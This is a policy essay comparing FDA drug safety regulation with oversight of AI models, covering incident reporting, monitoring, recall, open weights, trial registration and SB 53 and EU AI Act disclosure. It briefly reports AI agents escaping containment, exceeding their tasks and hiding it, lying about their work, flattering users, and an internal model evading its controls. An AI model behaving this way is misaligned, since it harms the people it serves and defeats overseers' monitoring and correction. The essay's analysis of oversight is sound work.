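The FDA can estimate how much a drug is used from prescriptions, but it has only a rough idea of what share of harms is reported. For AI agents, outsiders usually know neither the amount of use nor the share of harms reported. The same number of incidents could come from a dangerous model that few people use or a fairly safe one that runs a billion times a month. A developer that looks harder for incidents will also find more, so the company that publishes 19 cases may be safer than a rival that publishes none.

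Most of the billions of runs in OpenAI's review may have had no chance to attack anything, so their total may not provide the missing figure for use. We learn little about agents that can browse the web from an agent doing algebra without an internet connection. The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one. OpenAI lists the German wiki as a single case, while the researchers counted more than 15,000 edits.

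Public lists have the same limitation. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is an entry in a monitor that the organisation builds from news articles, so the monitor reflects what journalists cover. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list linked to METR's risk report, scores each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it tried to hide this. The list is more informative about the kinds of failure, but it can't show whether failures are becoming more common per hour of use.

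Drug regulators have a partial remedy that needs no figures for use. They compare the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular harm with the share among other drugs. Suppose that 40 of 400 reports about a new drug mention liver damage, compared with 2,000 of 100,000 reports about all other drugs:

(40 ÷ 400) ÷ (2,000 ÷ 100,000) = 5

If liver damage makes up five times its usual share of the reports about a drug, someone should investigate. An AI regulator could apply the same method to, for example, reports of agents lying about their work. It would need every major developer to report in the same categories, which a voluntary framework at one company can't achieve. The method would also miss a model that was worse than the others by the same factor in every category, because each category would still make up a normal share of its reports.

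### What a developer can see

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record every request and answer, and every action an agent takes, whereas a drug company doesn't know who took its drug on a given day, what else they took or how they felt afterwards. The developer could count its users exactly and find out within a day whether a new version refuses dangerous requests more often than the old one.

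Developers already search these records with AI. OpenAI says on its alignment blog that it uses models to search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow, for points where the user's mood worsened. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the company's rules for model behaviour, and the search finds problems that no user would have reported.

Records help only if someone examines them in time, as the Medicare case showed. Agents did not effectively disable the monitors or erase the evidence in any of the incidents on the METR-linked list, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. That may not hold for more capable agents.

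Monitoring has a price in privacy, which is largest for rare dangers. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of a billion conversations is dangerous, which makes 10,000. A filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It flags

9,000 + 1,000,000 ≈ 1,009,000

conversations, so reviewers would read about 112 for every dangerous one they found. The other 111 might include somebody's medical history or marital problems. A second, more accurate filter would reduce the number, but some people would stop asking sensitive questions if they thought a stranger might read them. Business customers often pay for a service that keeps no records at all, and a hospital may have a legal duty to insist on one.

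As a compromise, a regulator could work as Sentinel does and send the same query to each developer. The developer would run it on its own servers and return only totals, such as the number of requests for help with an attack and the share that the model refused, so nobody outside the company would read a conversation. The regulator would have to test each developer's filters on its own examples, because a poor filter would miss some of these requests and make the reported numbers too low.

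Even complete records of conversations don't show what happened afterward. A developer can see that a patient asked about insulin but not whether the patient went to hospital that night. The company that built the application, or the hospital, is more likely to know. In this respect AI monitoring is weaker than Sentinel, whose records contain the outcome but often little about what led to it.

### Recall and restricted distribution

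Companies carry out most medical recalls voluntarily. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by danger, and Class I is for products that could well cause death or serious injury. The agency can order the recall of a dangerous device. It can only request a recall for most drugs, but if the company refuses, it can go to court to seize the stock or withdraw its approval. A recall may mean a repair or a new warning instead of a return. In 2007 Medtronic recalled a type of wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, after about 268,000 had been implanted. Doctors left most of them in place, because removing a wire that still worked was often riskier than keeping it.

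The FDA can also allow a dangerous product to be sold to a limited group. It approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that doctors, pharmacies and patients registered. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests, and no prescription could exceed four weeks. Such controls work because a pharmacist can refuse to dispense the drug.

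A developer that runs its own model and sells access to it can decide whether to fulfil each request, as a pharmacist does with each prescription. It can block one kind of request, suspend a customer, or limit a risky ability to organisations it has checked, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. It can also go back to an earlier version faster than any drug company could replace the pills in people's homes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, within days because the update flattered users excessively and endorsed bad ideas. The update had done well in the company's tests before release.

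The law gives regulators less power to restrict or recall AI models than the technology would allow. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The California and New York laws on frontier models give regulators no such power. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that regulators be able to compel developers, deployers and hosting companies to restrict, suspend or retire a model after harmful effects, misuse or a leak.

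Withdrawing a product can also do harm. Doctors usually move patients from a withdrawn drug to another over days or weeks, but withdrawing a hosted model immediately stops every product that depends on it unless the product's maker has a replacement ready, as Fable's business customers found in June. A company can connect a different model quickly, but it has written its instructions and safety checks to suit the old model's behavior. The maker of an insulin app would have to repeat its tests and might need a new clearance from the FDA, leaving patients without the app in the meantime.

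A regulator will therefore hesitate most to withdraw the models that hospitals, banks and power companies use most, which are also the ones that could do the most damage. Besides the fallbacks that bank-style supervisors could require, it would help to require developers to keep the previous version available during a withdrawal, if that version is safe. Blocking only the dangerous function is usually better than withdrawing the whole model, if the developer can disable that function separately.

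### Weights that nobody can recall

Almost none of this works for an open-weight model. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the faulty one, and the developer can't see how they use either version. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but they kept circulating. The closest medical comparison is probably an implant, which is also hard to retrieve, but a surgeon knows which patients have one and can warn them.

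Hosting sites can still stop downloads of a model, as Hugging Face did in 2022 with GPT-4chan, which was trained on posts from an abusive internet forum and had already been downloaded more than a thousand times. A site can also attach a warning, require users to identify themselves, or tell a regulator about a model it can't remove everywhere, as the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests. Cloud companies can refuse to run a model, which matters for the largest ones because they need so much hardware. At one byte each, the parameters of DeepSeek's V3 alone fill the memory of more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Most individuals would have to rent that much hardware, but a criminal group or a foreign government could buy it, and smaller models run on a laptop.

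How much evidence a release needs depends on whether anyone can reverse it. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *B* its total benefit if it is safe, *h* the harm per month if it is dangerous, and *t* the number of months before the harm stops. Release is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × B > p × h × t

which means that the highest acceptable probability of danger is

p = B ÷ (B + h × t)

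Suppose *B* is 12 and *h* is 10. If the developer of a hosted model finds the problem and withdraws the model after two months, about as long as OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach, the limit is 12 ÷ 32, or 37.5%. If the weights are public and the harm lasts three years, the limit is 12 ÷ 372, or about 3.2%.

Suppose experts put the probability of danger at 30% before testing. On these figures, the hosted release is worthwhile even without a test. If a model passed the test from the earlier example, which passes 90% of good products and 10% of bad ones, its probability of danger would fall to 4.5%. That is still too high for the open release, which would need a better test or a second, independent one.

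The numbers are invented, and the gap could be narrower. Open weights have their own benefits, since researchers can study them freely and a business with its own copy can't lose the model overnight. But to justify the same 37.5% limit, those benefits would have to make the open release 18 times as valuable as the hosted one. The gap also narrows if the harm comes very quickly. If a hosted model helped somebody start an epidemic in its first week, withdrawing it would come too late. Thieves can also turn a hosted model into an open one by stealing the weights. For dangers like these, the evidence before release has to be strong whether the model is open or hosted.

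A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could first offer it as a hosted service and monitor it for several months. This would reveal many ordinary faults while the developer could still correct them, but it would reveal much less about deliberate misuse, because the people most likely to remove the safeguards can't do so until they have the weights.

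## What must be disclosed, and to whom

A model's developer holds most of the evidence for releasing it, so others can weigh that evidence only if the developer discloses it. Drug companies likewise hold most of the evidence about their drugs. Under medical law, different information goes to the regulator, to doctors and patients, and to researchers, and not everything the companies know becomes public.

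### Who sees what about a drug

The FDA sees the most, because it gets the company's whole application, trade secrets included.

Doctors get the prescription drug's label, a document of many pages that sets out what the drug is for, the dose, who must not take it, the side effects seen in trials and the drugs it interacts with. The Journavx label, for example, rules out combining it with certain medicines that slow its breakdown in the body, and patients are also told to avoid grapefruit. The most serious risks go in a box at the top of a label. Few doctors will read the studies behind these warnings, but they can rely on the label because FDA reviewers have read the studies and approved the wording.

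Researchers and the public can read the FDA's reviews of approved drugs and search ClinicalTrials.gov, a government registry of clinical trials. American rules require that most trials after Phase I be registered within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and that a summary of results be posted within 12 months of collecting the last data on the main outcome, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains.

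### The missing antidepressant trials

Registration matters because good results are more likely to be published than bad ones. Turner and colleagues (2008) measured the difference in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. They took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in all, and searched the medical literature for each trial.

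| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, seemed to show the drug worked. By the FDA's analysis, only 38 of the 74 trials, or 51%, had done so. The articles also made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the full data did, and 69% more effective in the worst case. The FDA had approved all these drugs, so the gap doesn't mean they were useless, but the articles gave doctors reason to think they worked better than they did. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the bad results or journals had turned them down.

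The FDA had the full set of trials because a company seeking approval must register its Phase II and III trials with the agency beforehand and report all of them. Comparing an article with the advance plan also reveals whether the article changed the question the trial set out to answer. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, a later analysis of 105 trials, describes how some negative trials were published as positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or swapping the primary outcome with a secondary one that had turned out better.

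Outsiders could not easily get these records. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers filed a freedom-of-information request, but the photocopies the FDA sent lacked the average results of nine trials in which the drug had shown no significant benefit. The researchers found four of the nine missing results on a drug company's website.

Reporting has improved since. In a follow-up with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs, and the articles exaggerated the average effect by about a fifth. Reporting on one drug, vilazodone, was as bad as any in the earlier study. Journals published both of its positive trials and none of its five negative ones. The paper lists public registry numbers only for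 the two positive trials.

### How well the registry rules work

In 2007, Congress made it compulsory to post clinical trial results, but many are still missing. The FDA (2026) calculated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the rules had submitted no results, and it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The share that reported on time is presumably well below 70%, because trials that reported years late don't count as missing.

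The FDA has seldom done more than send reminders. It can fine an offender $10,000 a day if trial results are still missing 30 days after a formal notice. According to a spring briefing by the law firm McDermott, *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, the agency had sent 232 preliminary notices and eight formal ones since 2013, and had never fined anyone. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported two more letters in October.

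Commercial secrecy can't fully explain why trial results go unreported. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026), an editorial in a French drug bulletin, reports that registries had results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials completed in France in 2021, but for only 21% of public-sector ones. Hospitals and universities usually have no product to protect, and many probably just never got round to submitting their results.

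The FDA can count missing trial results only because the trials were registered. Nobody can do the same for tests of AI models, because there is no public list of the tests developers have started.

### Who sees what about a model

European law gives regulators, companies that build on a model, and the public different information about it. California's SB 53 relies mainly on publication.

| Audience | Drugs in the United States | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
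|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The whole application, before sale | A technical file, on request | Summaries of the risks of internal use, usually every three months, and incident reports |
| People who put the product to use | A label that the FDA has approved | Documentation for companies building on the model | Nothing beyond what the public gets |
| Public and researchers | Trial registry and FDA reviews | A summary of the training content | A safety framework from large developers, and a report on each new model |

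The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of the European duties, which began in August 2025. The technical file must describe how the developer trained and tested the model and include the results. Officials must keep any trade secrets in it confidential. They see the file only after asking for it, whereas the FDA must read an application before the drug goes on sale. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice have also promised a report on risks and safeguards for the most capable models, around the time of release.

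The documentation for companies building on a model is the closest thing in AI to a drug label. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists its minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, rules on acceptable use, size, design, maximum input length and where its training data came from. The maker of the invented insulin app would find much of this useful. But the list doesn't include test results, known faults or groups of people for whom the model does badly, which a doctor looks for on a drug label. Article 53 requires the documentation to give a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations", so the app's maker could argue that it is entitled to this information. Adding these items to the list would be simpler, and the Commission can do that without a new statute.

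The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers to publish a report with each new model that states its intended uses and any restrictions on them. For a general-purpose model, the list of intended uses could be very short or very long. Larger developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must follow their own safety frameworks and, if they materially change one, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A separate California law, mentioned in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data.

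People on whom others use an AI system are easy to overlook when deciding who should be told what. The AI Now Institute distinguishes them from the "users", who are often companies. A patient gets a leaflet with the pills, but a job applicant may not know that their CV is being run through a model.

### What developers publish

When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards it added. The developer can use this card as the report required by SB 53 if it contains the information the law calls for. Some cards run to hundreds of pages, but length doesn't indicate whether a card includes the important information.

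*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic measurement of AI companies' transparency. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their inputs, their main model and its use. The average score was about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the middle, with an average of 36.

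Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Most published many test results, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests. AI21 Labs, the third-highest scorer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Published figures would have given a regulator little basis for applying a compute threshold.

The average had been 58 the year before, but the fall is hard to interpret. The 2025 index used new questions, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges. Six companies, including Anthropic, did not submit reports on themselves, so Wan and colleagues had to collect the information, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. Some of the decline was real, since Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share.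 The scores predate SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, so they are more useful as a baseline for the new laws than as a description of current disclosure.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies that sell mainly to businesses were much more open than the rest, scoring about five times as many points on data and other inputs. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions before they buy. If so, the maker of a medical app might get better answers from a small supplier that needs its business than from a large one that doesn't.

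Developers can publish a model's weights without explaining how they made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The EU nevertheless excuses developers of open-source models from the technical file and the documentation for other companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. Anyone can test such a model, but testing won't show what data it was trained on.

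### Why a reviewer of applications needs the model's records

The AI Now Institute calls documentation of base models and their training data the minimum needed to evaluate applications. The insulin app shows why. Its maker gives it 1,000 test questions, and it answers 86% correctly. Unknown to the maker, 300 of the questions were in the model's training data, and the model has memorised the answers. It gets only 80% of the other 700 right:

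300 + (0.8 × 700) = 860

The app will be wrong 20% of the time with new patients, not 14%. A reviewer could discover this by comparing the test questions with the training data, but Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much the two overlapped.

The word "minimum" slightly overstates the case. A large trial on new patients would reveal the 20% regardless of what was in the training data, just as the Swedish mammography trial could measure cancers without an account of how the software learned to find them. But trials of that size are expensive, and the FDA's discussion paper relies heavily on benchmarks, where the institute's point is strongest. Records of the model also help a reviewer decide what to test. If the training data contained few conversations in Spanish, the reviewer would know to test the app with Spanish speakers.

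More broadly, the institute credits the FDA with producing knowledge as well as blocking bad drugs, because companies that had to document their products learned more about them, and so did everyone else. An AI developer that has to record where its data came from may likewise find that it doesn't know. Investigators could also check these records later, like the quality records that device makers keep.

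### Registering AI tests before running them

An AI developer can leave out bad results more easily than a drug company can. Take a model that is too dangerous to release, and a test so unreliable that the model still has a 30% chance of a reassuring result. If the developer runs five independent versions of the test, the chance of at least one reassuring result is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

and a reader who sees only that result will have no idea that the other four exist. The developer needn't be dishonest. Its staff may sincerely decide, after an alarming score, that there must have been something wrong with the test.

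Registration would work much like it does for clinical trials. Before a test, the developer would record the model, the ability being tested, how hard the testers will try, and which score would count as a warning. Afterwards, it would have to report the result or explain why there wasn't one. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, so a legislature could start by requiring registration of the tests used for those thresholds.

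Registering every test would be a mistake. Developers run automated tests constantly during training, and bad results would be nearly as hard to find among a million entries as they would be with no registry. Red-teamers also need to follow up on whatever they find, which nobody can plan in advance. Medicine allows unplanned analyses too, as long as researchers label them as such and don't treat them as proof. The American drug rules exempt Phase I trials, and most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov by July 2024 fell outside the reporting law, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

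The exact questions would have to stay secret, as with the government's hacking tests, so a regulator could hold the full plan and publish only an outline until the test is over.

It is harder to stop developers from rehearsing a test before they register it. An AI developer can test in private, so it could run the whole test in an afternoon and register the plan once it knew the result. Registering the plan before training ends would help, because the final model wouldn't exist yet, but the developer could still practise on earlier versions. The alternatives are to have an outside evaluator run the test or to give inspectors access to the developer's computer logs. Registration alone would therefore catch carelessness and wishful thinking more reliably than fraud. That still seems worth the small effort of filling in a form, since much of the missing medical evidence is probably due to neglect.

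### Trade secrets and attackers

Trade secrets justify withholding some information from competitors, but not from a regulator. SB 53 is weaker than drug law on this point. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It must describe, as far as it can, what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The redaction section doesn't require it to send that version to the state, so an official who doubts the redactions must get it another way. Incident reports do go to the state, which exempts them from public-records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

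Some information, such as the exact prompts that get past a model's safeguards, would help attackers. A developer can withhold those prompts and still publish how many testers tried to get past the safeguards, for how long, and how often they succeeded. The success rate might encourage a criminal slightly, but it is more important that a hospital choosing between two models can see it. The developer should report any known way around the safeguards privately to the regulator and to companies that use the model, as software companies already do with unfixed security flaws.

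### Information that nobody can act on

A drug label matters because doctors can refuse to prescribe the drug and insurers can refuse to pay for it. Readers of an AI developer's safety framework often have no such choice. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 doesn't set any particular standards for what developers disclose. A developer could therefore announce that it will tolerate a large risk, do so, and still comply fully with the law.

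The state also has few means of checking what companies claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from a group that campaigns for AI regulation, points out that enforcement will depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the attorney general. *Trust but Verify* is more hopeful, presenting the law as a way of trusting companies to design their own precautions while public bodies verify their claims, though it agrees that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The two accounts are compatible if California builds that capacity, but for now the law relies much more on trust than on verification. Its modest requirements may explain why it passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state AI bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while those that mirrored existing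 industry practice had become law.

Because a large developer must follow its framework and may not make misleading statements about doing so, a precise promise is legally riskier than a vague one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed, but urged the company to replace qualitative thresholds with numbers and to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic can rewrite its framework without asking a regulator, which Vertex cannot do with its label.

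Public disclosure can have some effect even when no regulator acts on it. Journals reported antidepressant trials more honestly during a period when the FDA fined nobody, although Turner and colleagues' study can't show which of several reforms was responsible. Business customers can refuse a model with a poor system card, and journalists can compare what a company promised with what it did. This helps little when the developer uses a model only internally, since the model has no customers. The European Commission could restrict a model if the developer's file revealed a serious risk, but a California official who learned from a quarterly summary that an internal model was evading its controls couldn't use SB 53 to make the developer stop using it.
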